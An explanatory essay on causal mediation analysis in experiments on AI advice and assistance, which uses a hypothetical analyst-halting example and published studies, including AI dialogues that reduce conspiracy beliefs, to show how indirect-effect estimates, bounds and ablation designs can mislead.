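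Farach and colleagues decided on the mediation analysis after seeing how strongly scores correlated with length, and they had not preregistered the study. They describe sequential ignorability as a strong assumption that "may not hold". For instance, a pair that lost ten minutes to a failed video call would probably write less and also think less, and the analysis would attribute some of the effect of poorer thinking to the lower word count.

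The total effect is itself uncertain, and dividing it into parts doesn't make it more certain. The pairs who chose their own methods all worked in the morning, while the protocol pairs all worked in the afternoon. To explain the whole gap, tiredness alone would have to be nearly three times as harmful as the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research, but technical problems that afternoon could also have contributed. Only 71 of the 97 protocol pairs submitted a plan, compared with 93 of the other 97. Under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, the researchers put the effect between −7.01 and −3.34.

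Many pairs assigned to the protocol never carried it out. Of the 62 that submitted a plan and said how they had worked, 23 had been unable to meet. The researchers therefore conclude only that requiring this protocol, under these technical conditions, was associated with worse results than letting people choose. They do not claim that working with AI in pairs is harmful.

### Why "percentage mediated" misleads

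Studies often summarise a mediation analysis with one figure, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. For Task A, this was 32.6%, with an interval from 17.7% to 52.8%. The same study shows that this figure can be badly misleading.

In Task B, people worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI. Beforehand, one group had training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner", and the other had standard training in the software. The first group scored 0.77 points higher out of 20, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.223). Of this, 0.56 points came through word count and 0.21 did not, so the percentage mediated was 72.9%. That percentage was more than twice as high as in Task A, even though the effect through word count was only about a third as large in points. The percentage is high because the total effect is small, and the true total may well be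 zero.

The ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect is highly unstable when the total is close to zero. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports an indirect effect of −0.0033 and a total effect of −0.0019 for one measure of liver health. Dividing the first by the second gives 174%. The paper's own estimate, which summarises many simulated ratios, is 38.1%, with an interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. Even a precisely measured ratio can make a small effect look large. If an AI raised the halting rate from 30% to 30.3%, and 0.2 percentage points of the rise came through reading, then reading would mediate 67% of the effect but change only 2 in every 1,000 decisions.

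Effects of opposite sign cause a different problem, because one part can then be larger than the total effect. At one of the five firms imagined earlier, new information added 40 points to the halting rate and another pathway subtracted 11, leaving 29. Information therefore mediated 138% of the total, and the other pathway −38%. If the second pathway had subtracted 39 points, the total would be 1 point, information would account for 4,000% of it, and a manager who saw only the total would conclude that the AI had almost no effect. Imai, Keele and Tingley note that a total near zero can conceal large effects that offset each other, and that a programme of this kind could be improved by strengthening the pathway that helps.

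Even when every part has the same sign, as in the halting example, the percentage depends on how we treat the interaction. It is 16/29 = 55% in one order and 10/29 = 34% in the other. It also isn't the share of the effect that the firm could remove by controlling the mediator. Requiring everyone to read the file would remove 19 of the 29 points (66%), while taking the file away would remove only 4 (14%). Robins and Greenland show that a trial can estimate this share even when exposure and mediator interact, if it randomises both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the mediator's effect.

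Because of these problems, the software package *manymome* calculates the percentage only when all the effects have the same sign. A review of published studies, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, cites simulations in which the percentage was unstable with fewer than 500 participants, and found 21 papers that reported it from smaller samples. Farach and colleagues calculated their percentages from 164 documents in Task A and 210 in Task B. For samples this small, the review recommends reporting the indirect effect itself, in its original units and with a confidence interval.

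## Why does randomising the AI not reveal the mechanism?

Splitting the 29 points into direct and indirect parts required assuming that no hidden trait affects both whether analysts read the source file and whether they halt the project. Randomising the AI does not ensure this, because the coin toss determined only which analysts had the AI, and the analysts themselves chose whether to read the file.

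The usual assumption is sequential ignorability, which Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state in two parts:

- *The AI condition is as good as random.* Among analysts with the same measured covariates, having the AI is unrelated to how they would read or decide under either condition.
- *The mediator is as good as random.* Among analysts with the same covariates and the same AI condition, reading the file is unrelated to what they would decide if they read it or skipped it, with or without the AI.

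The covariates must be fixed before the AI is introduced. If both parts of the assumption hold, researchers can calculate the natural effects from the observed reading and halting rates. Randomising the AI guarantees only the part about the AI condition. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that no experiment can enforce the part about the mediator, even by randomisation.

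### An indirect effect that does not exist

Suppose half the analysts are experienced, and the researchers don't know which half.

| | Experienced | Inexperienced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file without the AI | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Read the file with the AI | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Halt without the AI | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Halt with the AI | 39% | 79% | 59% |

The totals are the same as before, but in this version reading the file has no effect. An experienced analyst with the AI has a 39% chance of halting whether or not she reads it.

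Of every 100 analysts with the AI, 40 read the file, and 35 of those are experienced. Readers halt (35 × 39 + 5 × 79) / 40 = 44% of the time. The 60 non-readers include 45 inexperienced analysts, and they halt 69% of the time. Reading seems to lower the halting rate by 25 points. Since the AI cuts reading by 40 percentage points, the standard calculation gives a natural indirect effect of 0.4 × 25 = 10 points and a direct effect of 19. The true figures are 0 and 29, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

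If the firm had recorded experience, the researchers could have compared readers with non-readers at each level of experience and found no difference. But they can't tell from the records whether some other relevant trait is missing. The same reading and halting rates would appear if no trait mattered and reading itself lowered halting by 25 points among analysts with the AI.

### A combination nobody can be in

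Even if the firm decides at random who reads the file, so that hidden traits no longer influence who reads it, the natural effects still depend on Y(1, M(0)). This is the decision an analyst would make with the AI if she read the file only when she would have read it without the AI. To observe it, researchers would have to see the same analyst both with and without the AI. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) cites Robins and Greenland's point that this requires a crossover trial with no carry-over, in which everything returns to its starting state between conditions. An analyst who has seen the AI's recommendation can't return to that state.

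Researchers fill the gap by assuming cross-world independence, which means that whether an analyst would read without the AI is unrelated to what she would decide with it, whether or not she read. This assumption can fail in the original example, where readers with the AI halt 35% of the time and non-readers 75%.

Suppose half the analysts are deferential. Without the AI, all the deferential analysts read the file because the manual says so, and 60% of the others read it. With the AI, 40% of each group read it. Those who don't read it halt 75% of the time in both groups. Reading lowers this to 10% for the other analysts, but only to 60% for the deferential ones, who stick with the AI's recommendation. Readers still average 35%. But if everyone with the AI read the file as they would without it, deferential analysts would halt 60% of the time and the others 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 75 = 36%. The average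 would be 48% rather than 43%, so the indirect effect is 11 points rather than 16.

Studying either condition on its own would not reveal the problem. When analysts have the AI, deference doesn't affect whether they read. Without it, deference affects halting only through reading. Randomising who reads would therefore produce the same 35% and 75%.

Andrews and Didelez describe a hypothetical medical case with the same structure. A gene slows walking in people who keep their natural knees and worsens scarring in people who have knee surgery. Walking speed and quality of life are not confounded within either group, but the gene links a person's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery.

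They also give limits on the direct effect that hold without cross-world independence. In the original example, they come from the possible values of the average of Y(1, M(0)):

Lowest = max(0, 20 + 75 − 100) + max(0, 80 + 35 − 100) = 15%

Highest = min(20, 75) + min(80, 35) = 55%

The natural direct effect could be from −15 to +25 points, and the indirect effect from 4 to 44, even with no hidden traits within either condition. Statisticians still argue about the assumption, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial one that mediation analysis needs. Controlled direct effects don't require it, because they set everyone's mediator to the same value.

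### Comparing only the people who read, used or followed

A simpler approach is to compare readers who had the AI with readers who did not. In the example with experienced analysts, readers halt 44% of the time with the AI and about 29% without it, a gap of 15 points. That gap is smaller than the AI's effect in either group, which is 19 points among experienced analysts and 39 among inexperienced ones. This happens because the AI also changes who reads, raising the share of experienced readers from about 56% to 88%.

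Dropping people who ignored the AI causes the same problem. If the firm kept only the analysts who followed the recommendation to halt, all of them would have halted by definition. The problem is less obvious in published studies. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) had people write a marketing campaign for a fictional start-up. They randomly assigned each participant a generic AI assistant, one with a profile of the participant's personality, experience and working style, or one with somebody else's profile. Of 461 recruits, they excluded 65 for using a different AI tool and 42 for not engaging with the study's interview chatbot and assistant. If the generic assistant drove more people to other tools, the 331 who remained were no longer randomly divided.

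A related mistake is to control for something the AI changed. Kelley and colleagues held the number of messages constant in their mediation analysis, although people with the personalised assistant sent 2.3 fewer messages on average. Each extra message was associated with a 0.06-point higher quality score. If extra messages cause higher scores, the personalised assistant lowered quality by about 0.14 points by shortening conversations, and the analysis leaves out that loss.

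### Mediators measured badly, late or in place of another

Suppose that in the original example, where reading does matter, the firm's log is wrong about a random fifth of analysts. The recorded reading rates are then 68% without the AI and 44% with it, so the AI appears to cut reading by 24 points instead of 40. Among analysts with the AI, recorded readers halt 46% of the time and recorded non-readers 69%. The estimated indirect effect falls from 16 points to less than 6, and the missing 10 points are wrongly counted as a direct effect.

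Measurement error and curved relationships can also make mediation appear where there is none, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. This can happen when a well-measured variable stands in for a poorly measured or missing one. Perhaps calling the project manager reassures analysts and reading the file does not, but those who read the file also tend to call. If the log covers only reading, the analysis will attribute the effect of the calls to the file. The firm might then require everyone to read the file and find that nothing changes.

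A mediator also has to come before the judgement. Kelley and colleagues measured "collective memory" by the finished campaign's word count, completed sections and marketing terms, all features of the work they were scoring. They measured "collective reasoning" by participants' ratings of the assistant after the task. Someone pleased with her campaign may rate the assistant more generously, in which case the campaign's quality affects the mediator instead of resulting from it.

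### Causes of the judgement that the AI changed

An AI's confident opening may make some analysts settle on a view early, and that certainty could lead them both to skip the file and to halt the project. If researchers leave certainty out of the analysis, it is a hidden common cause of both decisions. Even measuring certainty perfectly does not solve the problem, because the AI changed it.

The difficulty is again Y(1, M(0)). In that combination, her decision depends on how certain she would be with the AI, but her reading depends on how certain she would be without it. The two levels of certainty are probably related, because they belong to the same person, and nobody can observe both. Imai and colleagues call the inability to adjust for such variables an important limitation of their assumption. Robins's way round this requires the AI's direct effect on each person to be the same whatever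 the mediator's value. That requirement would fail in the original example, where the AI raises halting by 10 points if everybody reads and by 25 if nobody does.

This problem is probably common in studies of AI, because a conversation can change a person's confidence, effort and understanding within minutes, and each may affect the others before the person decides.

### Why separate mediators need not add up

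Kelley and colleagues estimated that the personalised assistant raised campaign quality by 0.59 points on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with the generic one. They tested three mediators separately and then together. One of these, "attention", covered features of the conversation such as strategic guidance and delegation.

| Mediator in the analysis | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
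| Attention alone | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Memory alone (p = 0.07 for the indirect effect) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning alone | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| All three together | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The separate indirect effects sum to 0.70, or 119% of the total effect, while the joint estimate is 0.20, or 34%. Each separate analysis adds up to the total effect (for example, 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59), but the "direct" effect in the attention row includes any effect that runs through memory or reasoning without passing through attention.

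Adding the rows can count the same effect more than once. Suppose an assistant draws people's attention to strategy, this improves their reasoning, and better reasoning adds 0.6 points to the campaign. Measured separately, attention and reasoning would each have an indirect effect of 0.6. These add up to 1.2, but the combined effect through both is only 0.6.

The joint estimate is 0.09 points smaller than the estimate for attention alone, and overlap doesn't explain the gap. The joint effect should include everything that runs through attention, so routes that avoid attention would have to subtract 0.09 points. Chance or bias in the estimates is at least as plausible. Testing attention alone requires assuming that memory and reasoning don't affect both attention and quality, which is hard to believe of a back-and-forth conversation. The joint analysis lets the three affect one another, but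 motivation or any other hidden cause could still distort it.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that personalisation helped than that it helped through attention and reasoning. Kelley and colleagues also argue that the gains did not come from trust, because the indirect effect through trust was only 0.03 (p = 0.46). That estimate has the same weaknesses, including that trust was measured after the task.

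### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. Imai and colleagues use two linear equations, one predicting the mediator from the AI condition and the other predicting the outcome from both the AI condition and the mediator. Each equation has an error term for what it leaves unexplained, and ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, so researchers try other values and recalculate the indirect effect for each.

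If the AI and the mediator don't interact, the indirect effect is zero when ρ equals the ordinary correlation between mediator and outcome within the AI conditions. That correlation is about −0.32 in the original example, but only −0.16 in the example with experienced analysts. The size of ρ is the square root of the product of two shares: the share of the leftover variation in the mediator that the hidden cause explains, and the share it explains in the outcome. Experience explains about 25% of the leftover variation in reading and 11% in halting, which is enough to erase the indirect effect. A researcher who had never thought of experience would still learn that a fairly modest hidden cause could erase it.

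Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.51 points on a seven-point scale through its effect on how much importance students placed on order. The estimate would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68. Allowing for sampling error, the sign would already be uncertain at a ρ of about −0.49. For ρ to reach −0.68, a cause that mattered equally for tolerance and the importance placed on order would have to explain 68% of the leftover variation in each.

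The direction of the hidden cause's effects also matters. The obvious candidate was political ideology, since conservative students might both care more about order and tolerate the Klan more. That would make ρ positive, and the true indirect effect would then be larger than the estimate.

The data contain no information about the value of ρ, so researchers have to judge which values are plausible. The share of variation that measured covariates explain can help them judge. This version of the method also covers only hidden causes that existed before the treatment, so it would not address the early certainty that the AI itself produced.

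### What the data allow without the assumption

Another approach is to drop the assumption about the mediator and calculate every indirect effect that fits the data. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, give formulas for yes-or-no variables, crediting the one for randomisation alone to Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto. Applied to the example with experienced analysts, where the true indirect effect is zero, they give these results:

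| What researchers assume | Indirect effect with the AI present |
|---|---|
| Sequential ignorability | 10 points |
| The AI is randomised and never makes anyone read who otherwise would not | −19 to +40 points |
| The AI is randomised | −39 to +59 points |

The ranges are bounds, like those in the bail trials, not margins of error. With randomisation alone, they always include zero and both positive and negative effects.

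*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) considers separable effects as an alternative to natural effects. Separable effects split the treatment into components, such as an AI summary that discourages reading and a recommendation that influences the decision directly. This avoids assuming cross-world independence, and a later trial could in principle test the remaining assumptions by giving people one component without the other. But when hidden causes affect both the mediator and the outcome, Breum and colleagues found that the limits on separable effects are the same as those on natural effects.

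### Testing only whether the mediator changed

Many researchers avoid mediation analysis and show only that the treatment changed a possible mediator. Blackwell and colleagues call this an intermediate outcome test. They reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals and found that 161 tested a mechanism. Only 16 of those (about 10%) used formal mediation analysis, while roughly 40% used an intermediate outcome test.

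The test needs only a randomised treatment, which makes it seem safer, but its usual interpretations rest on hidden assumptions. A change in the mediator does not establish a mechanism, because the mediator may not affect the outcome. In the example with experienced analysts, the AI cuts reading by 40 points, but reading has no effect on halting.

An AI can also affect decisions through a behaviour whose average rate it doesn't change. Suppose the AI makes 200 of 1,000 analysts stop reading the file and another 200 start. Of those who stop, 150 now decide to halt because they never saw the reassuring records, while those who start decide as they would have anyway. The reading rate stays the same, but the indirect effect through reading is a 15-percentage-point increase in decisions to halt.

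Blackwell and colleagues show that if the treatment moves everyone's mediator in the same direction or not at all, zero average change in the mediator rules out an average indirect effect. Under the same condition, a small average change means that any average indirect effect is also small. Even so, a change in the mediator does not show that an indirect effect exists, because the people whose mediator changed may respond to it differently from everyone else.

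Researchers reanalysed an experiment in which people read and summarised a story about an undocumented immigrant or a transgender person. The exercise reduced prejudice by 3 percentage points and raised concern about the group's suffering by 4. With randomisation alone, the indirect effect through concern could be anywhere from −39 to +50 points. Assuming that the story lowered nobody's concern narrows this range to about −5 to +4, which still includes both zero and the whole effect. For each of the four mediators they studied, the researchers found subgroups in which the story seemed to lower it. Subgroup estimates are noisy, but these gave the researchers reason to doubt the assumption and prefer the wider range.

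### Whether to attempt it at all

Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments can't remove some of the sources of bias. They make a similar case in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments* (Green, Ha and Bullock, 2010), where they suggest that experimenters measure many outcomes and begin to set aside pathways that the treatment leaves unchanged. They acknowledge that this assumes similar effects across people. Blackwell and colleagues did not find this caution in the work of researchers who use such tests.

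Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, reply that the study of mechanisms is "too important to abandon". They argue that most research depends on some assumption that nobody can test, so researchers should state theirs and report how far it can fail before the result changes. This part of their reply is persuasive because it gives critics something specific to dispute. If a researcher reports an estimate of ten points that would fall to zero if an unmeasured trait produced a correlation of −0.16, a critic can question whether a trait such as experience is that important. Critics have nothing so specific to question when a researcher only claims that the AI works by discouraging reading, or runs an intermediate outcome test without stating its assumptions.

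But a sensitivity analysis covers only the failures it is designed to test, and it can't make a weak design strong. Imai and colleagues write that no statistical method can recover information that the data don't contain, so they also propose experiments that need weaker assumptions.

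## How can an experiment test a pathway by changing it?

The firm could decide who reads the source file instead of only recording who does. Suppose it repeats the halting experiment with two more groups, one with the AI and one without, and requires everyone in them to read the file before deciding. In the original example, the AI's effect would then be 10 points instead of 29. Hidden traits can't explain the drop, because these analysts don't choose whether to read. In the version where experience drives both reading and halting, and the file changes nobody's mind, the effect would stay at 29 points, showing that the 10-point indirect effect produced by mediation analysis was false.

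### Fixing the mediator

The part of the effect that disappears when researchers fix the mediator is what Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, call the eliminated effect. It equals the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, which is 29 − 10 = 19 points if everybody reads. It differs from the indirect effect because it includes an interaction:

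Eliminated effect = natural indirect effect + (natural direct effect − controlled direct effect)

If everybody reads: 19 = 16 + (13 − 10)

If nobody reads: 4 = 16 + (13 − 25)

The experiment would give the firm the 19 and the 4, but not the 16. An eliminated effect can appear when the AI has no influence on the mediator. For example, if the AI left the reading rate unchanged at 80%, its effect would be 13 points, and compulsory reading would still lower that effect to 10 points.

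Acharya and colleagues accept this limit because they count both parts as mechanisms. In their main example, Americans judge Supreme Court nominees of different races. Respondents who know only a nominee's race may guess the nominee's party from it, so the researchers told some respondents the party. This removed most of the effect of race.

The design assumes that fixing the mediator affects the judgement only through the mediator's value. Someone told that a nominee is a Democrat must respond as she would if she had guessed it herself. This assumption would fail if the information made her think the survey was about parties. Similarly, analysts ordered to read the file may take the order as a sign that their managers distrust the AI. The drop from 29 points to 10 would then reflect the order as well as the reading. The firm could check this by ordering another group to read an equally long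 file with nothing useful in it.

### Parallel, crossover and encouragement designs

A common way to establish a mechanism is to run two experiments, one showing that the treatment changes the mediator and another showing that the mediator changes the outcome. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that both results can be positive while the indirect effect is negative.

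Suppose the AI makes 60% of analysts start reading a file and the other 40% stop. Reading lowers the halting rate by 10 points among those who start and raises it by 50 among those who stop. On average, the AI raises reading by 20 points and reading raises halting by 14. But the AI's indirect effect on halting is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−50) = −26 points, because the analysts it stops from reading are the ones reading would have made more likely to halt.

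Imai and colleagues propose four designs that link the two steps in one study. All four assume that when researchers intervene on reading, they change only reading.

| Design | What the firm would do | What it could estimate | What else it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomise only the AI for some analysts, and both the AI and reading for the rest | The average indirect effect | The AI's effect on each analyst is the same whether or not she reads |
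| Crossover | Have each analyst decide with and without the AI in random order, and fix her reading the second time at what she chose the first time | The average indirect effect, with the AI present or absent | The first round does not affect the second |
| Parallel encouragement | Follow the parallel design, but nudge analysts to read or skip the file | Limits on the indirect effect among people the nudge can move | The nudge never backfires |
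| Crossover encouragement | Follow the crossover design, but nudge a random group to repeat their first choice about reading | The indirect effect among people who repeat it only if nudged | The first round does not affect the second, and the nudge never backfires |

With the parallel design, the firm would subtract the average controlled direct effect from the total effect. If a coin toss decides who reads, that average is (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points, and the estimated indirect effect is 29 − 17.5 = 11.5. The true indirect effect is 10 without the AI and 16 with it. The estimate is wrong because the AI and reading interact, which the firm could see from the gap between the two direct effects, 10 and 25.

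A gap of zero would not prove the assumption correct, because the assumption has to hold for each person, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the true indirect effect, with the treatment present, is 100 points for everybody, but the formula gives zero. The treatment raises the mediator for half the people and lowers it for the other half, and both changes have the same effect on the outcome.

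Without the assumption, researchers can still calculate limits on the indirect effect. In the original example, these are the 4 to 44 points from the previous section, so the firm would at least know that the effect is positive, which it can never learn by randomising the AI alone.

The crossover design is meant to estimate the missing quantity, the decision an analyst would make with the AI if she read as she would without it. Analysts who start without the AI choose whether to read, then decide again with the AI while the firm holds their reading to that first choice. If the first round does not affect the second, 43% halt in the second round, and the indirect effect is 59 − 43 = 16 points. But an analyst who has already judged a project will remember her answer. The firm could use two similar projects instead, but would then have to assume that she would treat both alike.

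Imai and colleagues suggest a case where this problem is easier to avoid. Researchers could send the real résumés of Black job applicants to some employers and the same résumés under white-sounding names to others, choosing the employers at random. This changes the applicants' perceived race while keeping their actual qualifications, and no employer can compare the two versions.

Encouragement suits mediators that researchers can influence but not set, such as anxiety. Because it is a gentler intervention, it is also less likely to change something else. However, it provides information only about the people whose mediator it changes, and it can backfire. For example, researchers often try to raise anxiety by asking people to write about a frightening experience, but writing about a feeling can relieve it.

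### A three-arm design from advertising

*Algorithm or Creative?* (Pal and Susarla, 2026) adapts the parallel design to online advertising. When an advertiser tests two versions of an advert, the platform's algorithm shows each version to the people it predicts will respond to that version. A difference in results may therefore come from the advert or from its audience.

In a seven-day campaign on Facebook, they compared three arms:

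| Arm | What users saw | What the algorithm saw | Share of views by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Generic advert | Generic advert | 34.5% |
| Hidden signal | Generic advert | Wording aimed at women | 36.6% |
| Visible wording | "Women applicants encouraged" | Wording aimed at women | 35.9% |

Moving from the control to the hidden signal changed only the algorithm's information and raised the share of women by 2.07 percentage points. Making the wording visible then lowered the share by 0.68 points. The total effect was 1.39 points, so an ordinary two-arm test would have understated the algorithm's contribution by about a third.

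None of these differences was statistically significant (adjusted p-values of 0.48 or more), and the margin of error on the 2.07 is about 3.6 points either way. Pal and Susarla attribute roughly three-quarters of the shift to the algorithm, but that share is a ratio of two numbers that could both be zero. The 0.68 is also odd. The algorithm decides who sees an advert, so if it had been in the same state in both arms, visible wording could not have changed the audience. They suggest that users' responses altered the algorithm's behaviour during the week, but chance would explain a difference this small equally well.

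A random draw decides which arm receives the hidden signal, so the design does not need sequential ignorability. It does require the algorithm to behave the same way in the hidden-signal and visible-wording arms, which researchers can partly check by comparing the audiences.

A similar experiment on AI advice would need a way to change the mediator separately from the advice. In the halting example, analysts in the middle arm would have the AI, but the firm would show the file to a random 80% of them and withhold it from the rest, to match the reading rate without the AI. If being shown the file has the same effect as choosing to open it, 43% of this arm would halt, compared with 30% without the AI and 59% when analysts have the AI and choose whether to open the file.

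This comparison would match how many people read, but not which people. In the earlier example with deferential analysts, it would still give an indirect effect of 16 points, although the natural indirect effect is 11. The 16-point figure is useful if the firm wants to know what would happen if it restored the old reading rate at random. Researchers can't show or withhold trust or effort as they can a file, so they usually change the AI's behaviour or how it is described instead.

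### Removing one ingredient at a time

An ablation is an experimental condition that removes one part of the AI's treatment to see whether the effect shrinks. In the most detailed example, participants talk with an AI that argues against a conspiracy theory they believe.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the original experiments. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The paper first reported 2,190 participants, according to MIT IDE's *Information ‘Debunker’ Chatbot Draws Attention* (2024). *Science*, which published the paper, later alerted readers to inconsistent screening of participants and extra rows in the public dataset, as Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data, released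 in September 2026, include 2,044 believers in the main analyses and again show a reduction of about 20%.

In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers try to explain that effect with two new experiments and 2,193 participants. They consider four accounts:

- *Content.* The AI supplies evidence and reasoning that answer the person's own grounds for belief.
- *Source.* People defer to the AI because they see it as neutral or expert.
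- *Interaction.* The conversation works because it is friendly, personal, long or fluent.
- *Measurement.* The fall in belief comes partly from how the researchers asked about it.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI condensed their answer into one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI and rated the statement again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, compared a baseline conversation with seven variations.

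| Condition | What changed | Account tested | Fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – | 10.9 | – |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | Content | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform, not persuade | Content, interaction | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | Interaction | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
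| Adversarial | Participants were to debate the AI | Interaction | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| Overt | Participants learned that the AI would try to persuade them | Source | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's evidence | Measurement | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to +6.1) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the statement before elaborating on their evidence | Measurement | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to +3.4) |

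The differences adjust for initial belief, so they don't exactly match the raw falls. Only the No Facts condition clearly weakened the effect. Among people who began above 50, 5.7% ended below 50 in that condition, compared with 16.5% in the baseline.

The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, added a control group in which the AI discussed firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean explains little of the effect. The first experiment had no such group, so some of the 3.8-point fall without facts may be regression to the mean.

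Another group in the second experiment read one message written for them and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. After adjustment for initial belief, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). More people dropped out of the full conversation (5.1%) than out of the single message (0.8%) or the control group (2.4%). Even if nobody who dropped out changed their mind, the full conversation lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control, and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points more.

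### What changed when the facts went

The No Facts condition shows that something the instruction removed or added matters a great deal, but it does not establish that the missing facts made the difference. The instruction banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and other appeals to reason, so it removed argument as well as information. The AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

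The AI also used some other persuasive strategies more in its No Facts messages. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first messages on 16 strategies, which they grouped into five categories. Compared with the baseline, the No Facts messages scored 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence, and 0.77 lower on sources and experts. But they scored 1.83 higher on stories, metaphors and examples, and 0.58 higher on appeals to harm and empathy. In 91% of the No Facts messages, the AI asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

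The smaller drop in belief may therefore be due to the missing facts, to the stories and emotional appeals putting people off, or to both. A condition in which the AI kept its facts and told just as many stories would separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. *Just the Facts* acknowledges that the instruction removed several features at once and that it uses "facts" to refer to all of them.

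The ratings are more helpful for the Just-the-Facts condition. Its messages scored about the same as the baseline on facts and evidence but 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport, yet they reduced belief just as much. This is good evidence that a large effect does not require a warm, validating tone, although the researchers designed the condition to test persuasive intent.

In the Concise condition, the AI used about half as many words per conversation (588 instead of 1,226) but still made about two-thirds as many specific factual claims (17.7 instead of 26.2). Because the condition cut padding more than information, its results can't show that information is unimportant.

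The researchers then estimated how each strategy was associated with changes in belief, holding the experimental condition and the other strategies constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and the same increase in the use of sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. The estimates for rapport, stories and empathy were close to zero.

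This is a mediation analysis and has the usual weaknesses of that method. The AI wrote each message in response to a particular person, so people who gave specific, checkable reasons may have received more facts, and they may also have been easier to persuade. The estimates also imply that removing facts had a direct benefit of about 9 points, which is implausible. The estimated loss through facts and evidence in the No Facts condition is 11.1 points, which the researchers put at 69% of the total indirect effect. The total indirect effect is therefore a loss of about 16 points, more than twice the overall loss of about 7 points that it is meant to explain.

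The content account still fits the results best. The effect persisted when most of the rapport was removed and the facts were kept, but removing the facts and arguments eliminated most of it, even though the rapport remained. The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from those two randomised comparisons, and the mediation analysis adds little.

### "Not necessary" and "contributes nothing"

Six variations did not clearly differ from the baseline, but the experiment had only enough participants to reliably detect large differences. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect of 11 points. A feature that contributed 3 of those 11 points would usually have gone undetected.

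For the Concise condition, the largest loss in the interval is 1.5 points, or 14% of the baseline effect, so long messages probably contribute little. For the Overt condition, it is 6.1 points, or 56%, so that result doesn't rule out a much larger contribution. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is at least a 97% chance that each of the six variations kept half the effect or more. This suggests that none of the removed features is necessary for a large effect, though some could still add to it.

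The tests of the source account have another weakness. The Overt and Adversarial instructions added a sentence about persuasion or debate to the standard text, which asked participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants therefore read in the same paragraph that the AI wanted to change their minds and that it was neutral, so these conditions did not fully remove its appearance of neutrality.

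Removing features one at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. Suppose that either a friendly tone or a neutral introduction is enough to stop people becoming defensive. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still works, but removing both might halve the effect. To detect this, researchers would have to remove the features together as well as separately, which *Just the Facts* did not do.

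### Changing the label and keeping the text

Researchers can isolate the source pathway more easily when the AI's message is fixed in advance, because they can then change its stated author without changing its wording. The most complete version of this experiment pairs each true author with each stated author.

In the invented comparison from the start, 59% of analysts halted the project on an AI's advice and 52% on a human adviser's. Suppose the rate is 55% when the AI's text carries the human's name, and 56% when the human's text carries the AI's name. The text then accounts for 3 points of the 7-point difference and the label for 4. Comparing the four groups can also show whether the label matters more for one text than for the other, which would be an interaction.

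*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used such a design for relationship advice. Participants rated the AI-written advice higher in overall quality whether they were told that a human or an AI had written it. But about 31% failed a memory check about the task, which suggests that many barely noticed the label. A high rating also does not mean that the advice changed anyone's judgement.

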